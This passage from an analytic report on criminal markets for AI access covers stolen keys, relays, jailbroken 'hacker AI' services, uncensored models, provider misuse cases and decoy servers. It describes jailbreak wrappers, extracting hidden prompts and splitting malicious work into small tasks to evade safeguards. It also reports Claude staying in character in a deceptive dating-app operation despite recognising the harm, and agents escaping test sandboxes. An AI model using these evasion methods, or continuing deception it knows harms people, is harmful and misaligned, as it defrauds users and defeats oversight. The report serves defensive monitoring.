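A low resale price can indicate the most a seller pays for access. The relay that charges 5–15% of the official rate claims to use accounts with free cloud credit, such as the $100 that Amazon offered new customers. Reselling $100 of credit at those rates brings in $5 to $15, so if the claim is true and the relay is profitable, each account must cost the operator less than that. This limit doesn't apply to a seller with stolen keys, because the victim pays for every request.

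The real discount also depends on how long the access lasts. If a $6 account replaces a $200 monthly subscription but the provider bans it after three days, the customer needs ten accounts a month. These cost $60, so the discount is 70% instead of 97%. A replacement guarantee restores the full discount if the seller honours it.

Changes over time are harder to interpret. As with jailbreaks, a rising price could reflect either better security or greater demand. The percentage discount can also change because the provider changes its official price, even if the seller's price stays the same. An account offered at $20 is 80% below an official price of $100, and 90% below if the official price rises to $200.

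Prices don't show how many people buy, or whether the product is real. Okta could estimate one relay's audience only because its operators had accidentally left open a status page that listed 872 active users. Okta also found a seller, already banned from BreachForums, who asked $40 for an account with an AI video service and falsely claimed that the free trial would turn into a paid membership.

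A team that tracks prices should record each offer's price, model, usage limit, length of access and any guarantee, and compare only similar offers. Stolen streaming accounts sold in the same channels are a good unrelated product for comparison.

### Searching stolen data for keys

Many AI providers' keys begin with a fixed string of characters, so software can find them without understanding slang or any particular language. Teams also already collect much of the material they would need to search. Infostealer logs are a major product in the channels that Marjanov and colleagues followed, and those logs can contain keys and session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in without a password.

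Okta searched one batch of free logs posted on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The logs came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta found 561 different session tokens for Anthropic's services, of which 164 had not expired, and 24 still-valid API keys for four AI services. Sellers give away batches like this to attract paying subscribers, who may receive fresher data.

Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens, but that conclusion depends on counting Google and Microsoft logins, which also open email and other services. Google tokens were on 4,144 machines (71%), while Anthropic tokens were on 404 (7%). A team measuring the theft of AI access should report general-purpose logins separately.

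Keys also turn up outside criminal channels. For *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein searched files on VirusTotal for the key formats of the main providers and found 647 different keys. About 62% were for Gemini, and most of the files were Android apps whose developers had left a key in the code. Only three keys still worked. Fishbein suspects that providers scan VirusTotal and cancel any of their keys they find, although many of the files were also old.

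She concludes that stolen keys are of little use to attackers, but Google's cases contradict this. The difference is probably that providers can easily check VirusTotal, while the thieves in Google's cases mostly used cloud credentials whose theft nobody had yet noticed. A key's format therefore helps defenders most when the key appears somewhere they can read it.

### Where the comparison with stolen cards breaks down

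An AI provider can confirm that a key is real, but a monitoring team that logs in to check could break the law. Fishbein tested only whether each provider accepted the key and sent no prompts, but this still meant presenting somebody else's key without permission. Kirk reports that sellers advertise automatic "checkers" for stolen tokens. Using one would carry the same legal risk.

Many tokens contain an expiry date that a team can read without logging in. Expired tokens will not work, and an unexpired token may also fail because the user has logged out or the provider has cancelled it. At most, therefore, the 164 unexpired Anthropic tokens could still have worked on the day of release.

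Stolen data often circulates more than once. To recognize a key that appears again, a team can store a hash of it, report the key to its provider, and then delete its own copy. Two teams can also compare hashes without exchanging anything a thief could use. But a seller may post the same advertisement for "fresh accounts" every day, and this method can't identify the repeats because the advertisement contains no key to hash.

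Pooling makes stolen keys harder to track, because a gateway issues its customers new keys and the stolen ones behind it may never appear in a channel. Replacement guarantees also make the number of accounts an unreliable guide to the number of buyers, since one buyer may go through several accounts. If providers ban accounts faster, sellers need more of them to serve the same customers, so better enforcement can make the trade look larger.

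Even a confirmed sale doesn't show what the buyer did with the access. The buyer may be a student who wants help with code or a criminal using the victim's account to avoid being identified. Kirk points out that stolen access makes later crimes harder to trace to the person responsible. The provider may have the requests, but if they came through a relay, it may be unable to separate one customer's requests from another's.

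### The Storm-2139 case

Microsoft's action against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how much a provider can learn from its own records. According to the complaint it filed in a US federal court in Virginia in December 2024, Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that people were using paying customers' API keys to produce content that its Azure OpenAI service prohibits. It then established that the keys were stolen. The group had built software that let others generate images with the stolen access, and a relay that carried their requests to Microsoft.

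The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 the company named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It sorted the network's members into those who made the tools, those who supplied them, and those who used them, often to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. An advertisement could have revealed the first two roles, but Microsoft needed its own records to connect the stolen keys to the images.

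Channel monitoring became more useful after the seizure. Microsoft reported that members discussed the lawsuit in channels it was watching and tried to guess who the unnamed defendants were. Some suspected members also emailed the company's lawyers to blame others.

Most monitoring teams don't have a provider's records, but they can help the provider search them. If a team reports a stolen key and the time it first appeared, the provider knows which account to examine and what date to start from. The provider can also look for unusual requests before that date, since the thief may have used the key before offering it for sale.

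## Finding out what is behind an advertised criminal AI service

An advertisement for a criminal AI service doesn't prove the product exists. To investigate one, an analyst records the listing, traces the seller, gets access, tests the product, identifies the backend model and estimates how many people pay for it. In the cases researchers have described in most detail, the service ran on somebody else's model. Some advertised services did much of what their buyers wanted, while others took the money and delivered nothing.

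### Recording the listing and tracing the seller

A team should save the listing's full text and images, along with the price, the payment details, and the model and features the seller claims. The images are useful because sellers post screenshots of their product in use. For *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected 45 prompts from such demonstrations, 35 of which requested malicious code, and later sent many of the same requests to the services.

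The record should also include the date of the latest check, because a listing can stay online after its product stops working. Lin and colleagues found 25 listings in 2023, and 24 of them were still online in March 2024. Of the nine products they had obtained, only four still worked.

One seller can account for many listings. In the same study, a single vendor posted 11 of the 25, across two markets. Analysts can link listings by comparing contact details, payment addresses, wording and screenshots. A shared cryptocurrency address is better evidence than a shared username. Different addresses don't prove different sellers, because payment software can create a new address for every sale.

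A shared product name is even weaker evidence that two services are connected. The original WormGPT announced its closure in 2023, but in 2025 the security company Cato Networks found two new variants running on two different models, according to CyberScoop. Sophos describes a forum announcement for "Apex AI", a tool that supposedly writes several kinds of malware, and warns that it is unrelated to a legitimate product with almost the same name. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) covers the security company Trellix's work on APEX AI and MessiahGPT, and its title mentions an $8 subscription and an uncensored model. The two Apex products may be the same, but an analyst should count them separately until a seller account, payment address or website connects them.

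A seller's reputation can also mislead. The seller of Apex AI, which Sophos reported on, had good feedback but was known mainly for building websites and control panels. WormGPT's vendor had the oldest account of those Lin and colleagues studied, dating from January 2021, but the researchers paid for WormGPT and never received it.

### What happened when researchers paid

For *Malla*, Lin and colleagues searched five dark-web markets and four forums with 145 keywords and collected 13,353 listings dated from 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. GPT-4 filtered the listings, and people checked what remained. This left 25 listings (0.19%) for 14 services, the earliest from April 2023.

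Of the paper's 212 malicious applications, 198 were chatbots that people had published openly on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where users can build a chatbot on an existing model. Describing all 212 as services for sale underground therefore overstates the number about 15 times. The researchers found 749 chatbots on the two sites by keyword and used software to flag those with suspicious descriptions. They sent the flagged chatbots malicious requests, three times each, and kept any that gave at least one usable answer. The paper doesn't report how many ordinary chatbots would also have given one.

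To obtain the 14 services, Lin and colleagues first asked each seller for a free sample, under rules agreed with their university's ethics board. They received two samples and bought seven other products. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access automatically, but received nothing. The seller of a service called DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked what it could do, and refused to sell.

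Three of ten payments produced nothing. With so few purchases, the true failure rate could be from about 7% to 65%, and it may have changed since 2023.

A team that plans to buy access should first determine the legal limits on paying criminals. Before paying, it should also set a deadline for delivery and keep its questions to the seller few. If nothing arrives, the team should record "paid, no access after 14 days" rather than "scam", because a closed server or a misdirected payment would have the same result.

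### Identifying the backend model

Two of the nine products in *Malla*, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were just jailbreak prompts. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind the other seven. They read the source code of WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, read the page that hosted XXXGPT, and examined the data that passed between their computer and BadGPT. They had only clues for DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, so they trained a classifier to recognise each model's style.

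The researchers sent 20 malicious coding requests to each of six candidate models, repeating every request six times at each of 21 randomness settings. A classifier trained on the 15,114 usable answers distinguished the models with precision and recall of 87%. It attributed DarkGPT to OpenAI's Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an openly downloadable model. All three results matched the clues.

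Such a classifier always returns one of its candidates, even if the real model isn't among them. It may also fail when a service adds hidden instructions that change the model's style. The clues are therefore an important check. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a later study with the same lead author, cites a report that EscapeGPT ran on GPT-J, an early open model. But GPT-J was one of the six candidates, and GPT-3.5 appeared by name in EscapeGPT's traffic, so GPT-3.5 is better supported for the copy the researchers tested.

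Six of the seven services ran on OpenAI models. The paper describes two of these models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, as "uncensored" because they answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. They were available only through OpenAI, so when OpenAI retired both in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working.

The study found eight backend models across the services and the public chatbots, including GPT-4, two versions of Claude, and Pygmalion-13B, an open model for role-play. GPT-3.5 was the most common and was behind 174 of the 198 public chatbots.

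Lin and colleagues also recovered 182 jailbreak prompts. Three came from the services' code, and 127 were visible on the chatbots' pages. The researchers obtained the other 52 by getting chatbots to repeat their hidden instructions. On chatbots whose instructions were public, this method succeeded 93% of the time, and the recovered text was close to the original but not always identical.

More recent investigations have used the same kinds of evidence. CyberScoop reported that a researcher at Cato Networks got access to both WormGPT variants and traced them to xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, partly by getting one or both to reveal hidden instructions. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examined Kriminal, a service its sellers present as an original model. Code that the website sends to every visitor lists Grok as the main engine for all chats. It also lists models from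 Mistral and Meta, which Kriminal reaches through a company that routes requests to many providers.

ThreatDown's account of the service also includes Claude, but on weaker evidence. The site offers Claude for long documents at 15 cents a message, but its code doesn't show where the access comes from. As the previous section explained, a relay may deliver a different model from the one it sells, so even Kriminal's operators may not know which model their customers are getting.

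When ThreatDown asked the service which model it was, the reply was Grok 4, but the code lists versions of Grok 3, a different model from the same company. ThreatDown rightly treats the reply as only a hint, because the operators can instruct a chatbot to give any name.

| Evidence of the backend | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | WolfGPT, Evil-GPT | The copy may be out of date |
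| Website code or network traffic | Kriminal, BadGPT | The operators may have changed the model without updating the label |
| A hosting site's page | XXXGPT | A demonstration copy may differ from the paid product |
| The style of the answers | FreedomGPT | The real model may not be among the candidates |
| The service's own answer | Kriminal | Hidden instructions can dictate it |

If an advertised service uses a provider's model, the provider's records can show this. A team that suspects a particular provider can send the service a test message containing a unique, meaningless phrase, then give the provider the phrase and the exact time it was sent. If the provider finds the phrase in its logs, it knows which account supplies the service. The provider can't find the phrase if the service runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

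Identifying the backend also tells a team whom to notify. SiliconANGLE notes that Grok's terms forbid both jailbreaking and reselling its output. ThreatDown considers Kriminal hard to remove because it rents its parts from about a dozen companies, each of which sees only part of the operation. Most of those parts are easy to replace, but a service can depend heavily on its model, as the end of WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT shows. Kriminal could probably survive the loss of Grok, since its code already lists alternatives, but its answers might get worse.

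### Thousands of models and 32 listings

There are now far more possible backends than the six candidates in *Malla*. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face but only 32 forum listings about them. The number of new uncensored models per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

The researchers tested a sample to check that these models were less restricted. They sent 55 harmful questions to each of 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models answered 69% of the questions and the ordinary ones 23%. For questions about malware, the figures were 89% and 30%.

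Several things could explain why so few listings mention uncensored models. People can download them for free, so there is little to sell. Experienced forum members also give newcomers scripts and instructions for building their own replacements for WormGPT and FraudGPT, and many readers of one such thread may not need to buy anything. Most uncensored models also probably have nothing to do with cybercrime.

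The search may also have missed some sellers, because its keywords came from the names of uncensored models, and a seller who claims to have built an original model has a strong reason to leave out the real name. The leaked service described below ran on an ordinary Mistral model but was presented as an unrestricted AI. The search would find an advertisement like that only if it contained one of the keywords. The 32 listings are therefore only the forum posts that name or describe these models, and the number of services that run on them could be much higher.

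Monitoring teams can learn from forums which uncensored models criminals recommend, but forums are a poor place to measure the supply of these models. Hugging Face shows which models are available and how often people download them. Directories of AI tools can lead to working applications. The study examined 188 web applications from such directories, identified 543 backend models, and confirmed that 173 of them were uncensored. A team could combine the sources by taking model names from forum advice, downloading those models, and adding them to the candidates for its own classifier.

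A classifier would rarely need to distinguish all 11,598 models. Of the 5,294 whose files state their basic design, 86% use Llama, Mistral or Qwen2. A classifier that identifies only the family is easier to build, and knowing the family is often enough to show that a supposedly original product is an adapted open model.

Removing a model from Hugging Face has a limited effect. A third of the uncensored models had also spread to at least one of five other hosting sites, and a service that already has a copy can keep using it.

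### Testing what the service can do

Lin and colleagues sent 31 malicious requests to each of the nine products, three times each. For code, they checked whether the answer contained a program, whether it compiled, and whether it evaded VirusTotal's scanners. They scored phishing emails with a standard readability formula and a spam filter, and phishing websites by whether they worked in a browser. The table shows some of the results as shares of all answers.

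| Service | Price | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails | Working phishing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 87% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

A service's price did not predict its quality, and identifying the backend doesn't tell an analyst how well the service works either. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all ran on GPT-3.5, but the share of their generated code that compiled ranged from 5% to 67%. Part of the difference must come from how well each seller got around the model's restrictions.

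Code that compiles may still be useless to a criminal. The researchers asked the services for programs to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system and received 50, of which 22 compiled. None worked against a real copy of the system. On a training platform of deliberately vulnerable programs, seven of 39 attack programs succeeded, so some services could produce basic attacks of the right general type.

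The services' phishing material was also easier to recognise than what criminals already had. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. Participants saw no sender or web addresses, which often expose a fake, so these rates may not apply outside the survey.

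All these results come from 2023 models tested in September and October of that year, so they provide very little evidence of how well a service built on a 2026 model would perform. The scoring method is still useful, although a team using it has to collect working malware and phishing pages.

Lin and colleagues scored the public chatbots and two free open models in the same way. On average, 26% of the code answers from chatbots on Poe compiled, and 30% of those from FlowGPT. About a fifth of the chatbots' phishing emails were readable, and about a fifth of their phishing sites worked. Pygmalion-13B, one of the open models, did better on code (47% of its answers compiled) and emails (all were readable), but none of its phishing sites worked. The four best services in the table beat it on code, but BadGPT and XXXGPT, which cost $120 and $90 a month, did worse than it on both code and emails.

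The researchers also ran 96 public jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and found that code from most of the services resembled the jailbreak output more closely than code from other services did. One MakerGPT program had a similarity score of 0.84, where 1 means identical. The public jailbreaks had produced 3,908 answers, compared with 146 from the services, so a close match by chance was more likely. But average similarity to the jailbreak output was also slightly higher, which suggests that some buyers paid for something they could have had for free.

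A safer test uses a fixed set of questions whose answers would do no harm if someone stole or published them:

| Questions | What they show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary writing and coding tasks | General ability, for comparison with known models |
| Public events from successive months, with web search switched off | Roughly when the model's training data ends, which rules out some candidates |
| Harmless requests that the official models refuse | Whether the service has removed restrictions |
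| Each advertised tool, aimed at a server the team owns | Whether the tool exists |

For the third group, the team can try a long list of tasteless but harmless requests on the official models and keep the ones they refuse. For the fourth, if a seller advertises an automatic port scan, which checks a computer for open connections, the team can ask the service to scan a disposable server and then read the server's log. If the log shows no connections, the service made up any results it reported.

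The team should send the same questions to the official version of the suspected backend and to a free uncensored model. Without this comparison, a high score shows only that the service can answer questions. The question set also needs to be fairly large. If the service answers 45 of 50 restricted questions and the free model answers 40, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the same rates on 200 questions (180 and 160 answered) would probably reflect a real difference.

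A monitoring team can't learn how well a service writes malware by asking it harmless questions. If a client needs to know whether the service will attempt it, software can send a request for malware, record whether the service refused, and delete the answer before anyone reads it. Testing whether the malware works requires an isolated laboratory and legal advice, and few monitoring teams need to do this.

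### Estimating customers and income

*Malla* reports that WormGPT earned $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, based on 84 payments that Lin and colleagues traced to one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address. The real total was probably closer to $10,000.

The paper reports that the addresses received 0.2414 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, which it values at $26,783 and $1,542. Those values imply prices of almost $111,000 per bitcoin and about $640 per ether, but during that period a bitcoin cost less than $32,000 and an ether more than $1,500. The two dollar amounts are very close to the prices of one bitcoin and one ether in mid-October 2023, when the researchers finished collecting listings. The researchers appear to have added the two prices without multiplying each by the number of coins.

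Multiplying the amount of each coin by its price gives about $6,470 in bitcoin and $3,720 in ether, or $10,190 in total. At prices during the summer, the total would be between $10,000 and $12,000. The $10,190 total also fits the advertised subscription price better than the published total does. It means an average payment of $121, close to WormGPT's monthly price of €109, or about $120. The published total would mean an average payment of $337.

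The 84 payments suggest that at most about 84 customers used those addresses, since some may have paid more than once. The sellers may also have had other addresses. Some of this income came from people who never got access, including the researchers and several forum users, so payment records can't prove that the seller delivered.

A leak can provide much better figures. *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), published in the trade publication Открытые системы, reports that analysts at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of one unnamed service. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had bought access. Counting every registration as a customer would have made the number of paying customers look about 20 times larger than it was.

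A seller's own figures are weak evidence about its business. Kriminal, for example, claims on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. If every message cost the standard 10 cents, the service would have earned $1,840 so far. If every active user had the cheapest subscription, at $12.99, it would earn almost $30,000 a month. Both estimates rely on the seller's figures, which may be invented. The low number of messages makes the second estimate less likely, because the cheapest subscription includes about 200 messages a month.

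Companies that trace cryptocurrency can connect payments across many addresses. One of them, TRM Labs, helped Microsoft disrupt EvilTokens, an AI-powered crime service. A monitoring team can help by saving the payment address or checkout page from each listing before the seller changes it.

### Repackaged, fake or good enough?

The leaked service is the clearest case of false advertising. It ran on an ordinary open Mistral model instructed to act like an AI without restrictions, and it based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. The advertised port scanning and shape-shifting viruses did not exist. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that buyers got a summary of published material, and that such services sell for $60 to $700.

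BI.ZONE found that most tools sold on forums for automating a whole attack rely on open-source security-testing software. These tools can produce a step-by-step plan, but some of the steps don't work, and a buyer without technical skills is likely to get stuck. BI.ZONE's broader conclusion that even the most advanced models can't carry out an attack on their own is out of date. Positive Technologies and ITMO examined 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks, and in five of them the model acted with little or no human help. These included tests in which AI agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into real systems.

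Trend Micro takes the opposite view, writing that criminal use of AI has moved from experiments to industrial production. There is good evidence that some services work. The Cato researcher found that both WormGPT variants were largely unrestricted and wrote phishing emails and a password-stealing program on request. Rapid7 reports that FraudGPT has changed from a standalone model to a basic wrapper around jailbroken commercial ones, and that it remains popular. Most of its buyers want help with fake login pages, convincing emails and scam scripts, and don't need advanced malware.

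Prices also seem to have fallen. Most monthly subscriptions in *Malla* cost between $65 and $199. Kriminal starts at $12.99, and CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) gives $20 to $50 a month as the usual range for subscriptions. The samples differ, though, and the $60 to $700 range shows that expensive offers still exist.

The two views are compatible, because a repackaged model can still be useful to someone who wants a hundred phishing emails and needs a model that won't refuse to write them. The evidence so far supports the sceptics on where the technology comes from, since none of the services discussed here whose backend researchers have identified ran on a model the seller had built. The other side is right that some of these services answer requests that the official product would refuse. In 2023, the best services beat two free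 open models at writing code and building phishing sites, but that doesn't show that services sold in 2026 are better than what a moderately skilled person could set up for free.

Repackaged open models are also becoming more capable. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. An open model repackaged and sold in December 2026 could therefore perform about as well as the leading closed models did between November 2025 and July 2026, provided that the seller uses a recent one. Many sellers can use an older model if their customers can't tell the difference.

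These tests would help settle the disagreement:

| Test | Result if the sceptics are right | Result if cheap, useful services are common |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and wait | Often no access | Usually access within days |
| Send questions that the official model refuses | Refusals, or bold talk with no useful content | Full answers |
| Send the same questions to a free uncensored model | Similar or better answers | Worse answers |
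| Aim the advertised tools at a test server | Nothing happens | The tools work |
| Repeat the tests every week for two months | The service closes or starts refusing | Results stay stable |

The third test is the most important because it shows whether buyers get anything for their money. Kriminal, for example, could pass the second test because it uses Grok, but ThreatDown's article doesn't compare Kriminal's answers with those of a free model.

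The choice of services matters as much as the tests. Investigators tend to pick famous services or ones that have attracted complaints, and neither group represents the whole market. A better study would merge duplicate listings, choose services at random from the resulting list, and report every purchase, including failures. If 30 out of 100 purchases produced nothing, the true failure rate would be between about 21% and 40%, a much narrower range than the ten payments in *Malla* allow. At $20 to $50 each, a month's access to 100 services would cost $2,000 to $5,000. That is cheap for a research project, but all of the money would go to criminals, so it would be better for several teams to share one set of purchases.

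## Misuse that never appears in the channels, and the other evidence for it

In April 2026, an app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake profiles on its own dating apps. Over two weeks, the studio used them to chat with at least 25,000 people. It had nothing to sell to other criminals and no reason to discuss its methods on a forum, so a team watching criminal channels would probably have missed the operation. Outsiders know about it because Anthropic, which had the studio's requests, described it in a September 2026 report on misuse.

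Other evidence comes from police, victims, investigators of computer break-ins, and researchers who set up decoy servers. These sources cover some of the misuse that never appears in the channels, but they have gaps too.

### Who leaves little trace

| Who | Why channels show little | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| People with ordinary accounts and ordinary-looking tasks | They need no jailbreak, stolen key or special service | The provider's records, if someone reads many conversations together |
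| People who run models on their own machines | They need no supplier after the download | A seized computer, or malware that calls the model |
| Closed crews | They talk only to people they know | The provider's records, break-in investigations, arrests |
| State groups | They have their own staff and tools | The provider's records, break-in investigations, governments |
| People with no tie to cybercrime | They don't visit criminal forums | The provider's records, journalists, regulators |

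Even the provider can find it hard to recognise misuse when the individual tasks look ordinary. In one of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to get around European export controls. The manager asked for help with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, all of which looked mundane. In another case, an Iranian operator broke malware and phishing projects into small web-development jobs. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less reliable when the work was split into smaller tasks.

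Misuse that runs on a private model can also be beyond the provider's reach. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a system for Mali's state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped the design work but not the surveillance. The small number of forum listings for uncensored models doesn't show how many people use such models privately.

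Closed crews may still leave traces of their other business in the channels. Anthropic describes a person who searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys and also ran a stolen-card shop through Telegram. The person was a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion. A channel monitor could have found the shop, but an advertisement for stolen cards doesn't reveal that the seller used Claude to develop the shop.

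### How Anthropic found its cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The September 2026 report gives examples of several of these.

In May 2026, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve covert access to AI models. The platform's developers used grey-market resellers for their own work, so someone monitoring resold access might have found those resellers, but would not have seen the scientists' questions. Anthropic mentions no earlier signal from a criminal channel. It banned the accounts, but the operator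 returned within days. The case is evidence that people evaded controls for risky research. It doesn't show that they were building a weapon, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

In a second case, All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, alerted Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator there was using Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a radio station. Some of the material spread through Telegram channels, but these channels carried it as propaganda for the public, and nobody was offering AI goods in them.

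Two fraud cases differ mainly in whether the operator had other criminals as customers. Anthropic's August 2025 report includes a bot that wrote messages for romance scammers. Its operator offered it to other scammers on Telegram, so a channel monitor had a chance of finding it. The dating-app studio kept its whole operation in-house. It ran roughly three AI profiles for every real person and paid the real people to handle video calls. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, while users paid to keep chatting.

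The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation showed the deception or the payments. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where it had identified the harm in its reasoning. The report doesn't explain how Anthropic first noticed the studio, and it mentions no warning from a channel. The studio got its access through Chinese resellers, but so do thousands of the resellers' other customers.

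The report covers nine influence operations, which are covert efforts to manipulate public opinion. Anthropic credits its own detection and investigations for seven, All Eyes on Wagner for one, and a tip from OpenAI for the other. None is reported to have begun with a signal from a criminal channel, but propagandists have little reason to visit crime forums. Such a signal is more likely in the main hacking cases, but the report doesn't give the original lead for those. Anthropic also pays vendors to monitor channels, so some of its leads may have started there.

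A monitoring team can check this by searching its archive for the aliases, web domains and other traces that Anthropic publishes from its cases. If it finds messages connected to three of 20 cases, its recall for notable cases is about 15%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 38%. The team should count only messages posted before the provider's report, and note separately whether they mentioned AI.

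### What providers miss

Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, so they can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which gives a broader count. But the number of accounts can exceed the number of people, because one person can use many. For example, one person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news. The number of bans also rises when detection improves, even if misuse stays the same.

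A provider sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. The platform for life scientists sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and it used a service that keeps no record of conversations. The dating-app studio used one company's model for conversation and others for images and suggested replies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people may use different models at different stages of their work. Providers can combine their partial views by sharing information, as OpenAI did in its tip to Anthropic.

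Providers also cannot see the results of misuse directly. Anthropic can see an influence operation prepare its material, but needs other sources to learn whether anyone read it. It identified one network that published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which attracted little visible engagement. A count of articles would have greatly overstated the network's influence.

The companies' descriptions of how much AI helps criminals have changed quickly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its existing work more efficient and less prone to errors. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, it was describing "industrial-scale" use. Anthropic's September report describes a theft of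 data from about 200 organisations in which AI agents did nearly all the work.

Much of this change is most likely due to real progress, because the models became far more capable in that period. But the reports can't show how fast that progress happened, since each company chooses its own cases and the mix of crimes varies from one report to the next.

### Break-ins and malware

Incident responders, whom organisations call after a break-in, work from what the attacker left behind. They can establish which files the attacker took and how much damage the attack did, but often not whether the attacker used AI. Google's researchers have an unusual advantage because they can combine Mandiant's investigations with information from Gemini. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page also lists a newer tracker, which covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

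AI use is easiest to identify when malware calls a model as it runs. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals were deploying such malware in real operations. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) describes programs that requested source code from Gemini during an attack. An analyst who captures such a program may find the prompt or API key inside it, and the provider can then search its records for matching requests.

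If an attacker had AI write the program beforehand, the finished file may contain no sign that AI wrote it. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. A victim's analysts might have seen only a series of new files. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on one of the group's methods, which redirected guests on hotel Wi-Fi to malware. Anthropic's records showed how the group used Claude to run its operations.

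Incident response covers organisations that notice a break-in and can pay for an investigation, but an individual who loses savings to a fake investment adviser rarely gets one.

### Decoy model servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, has no legitimate users, so any contact with it is worth examining. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis built decoys that imitate Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own computer. Ollama requires no password by default, and many owners leave it reachable from the internet. The paper cites a study that counted 152,137 exposed installations over 362 days. Anyone who finds one can use its owner's models without buying access in a channel.

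The researchers set up four decoys, two in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed replies, while the other kept track of its visitors and could do simple sums or repeat a phrase. None used a real model. The decoys ran for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

| What visitors did | Requests | Share |
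|---|---|---|
| Checked the software or the list of models | 230,841 | 79% |
| Sent text to a model | 56,063 | 19% |
| Tried to download, create, upload or delete models | 3,983 | 1% |

About three quarters of the prompts were greetings, sums, or requests to repeat or reverse text, probably sent to test whether a working model was there. Only 19 prompts, about one in 3,000, asked for something clearly harmful, such as a recipe for an illegal drug. Nobody used a decoy to launch an attack on a third party.

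Visitors did try to attack the servers themselves. Some tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency or to read stored passwords. Others tried to change a model's instructions so that it would ask its users for bitcoin. Visitors also made 501 attempts to download uncensored models, which suggests that some wanted a model that wouldn't refuse. The study provides much better evidence of attacks on AI servers than of crimes committed with AI.

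The low number of harmful prompts partly reflects the decoy's design. A visitor who asks an arithmetic question and gets a fixed reply may conclude that the server is fake and leave before asking for anything else. Elzer and colleagues suggest that a future decoy could run a small real model. That would keep visitors longer, but the researchers would have to stop the model from helping them.

The 2,793 addresses include legitimate research scanners, and one person can use many addresses, so the total is not a count of criminals. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, so a larger network would probably have attracted many more. A decoy also can't record anyone who runs a model at home or pays for an ordinary account.

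### Police cases and victim reports

Police can seize a suspect's computer, read the conversations on it and ask the provider for account records. A successful prosecution can therefore connect a named person, a model and a victim more firmly than other sources can. But prosecutions may take years and cover only suspects whom police can identify and reach. Private companies can do some of the investigation earlier, as Microsoft did in its lawsuit over Storm-2139.

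Court records may also leave out the use of AI. A prosecutor who can prove a fraud from bank transfers doesn't need to prove who or what wrote the emails. A count of convictions that mention AI will therefore be lower than the number of convicted people who used it.

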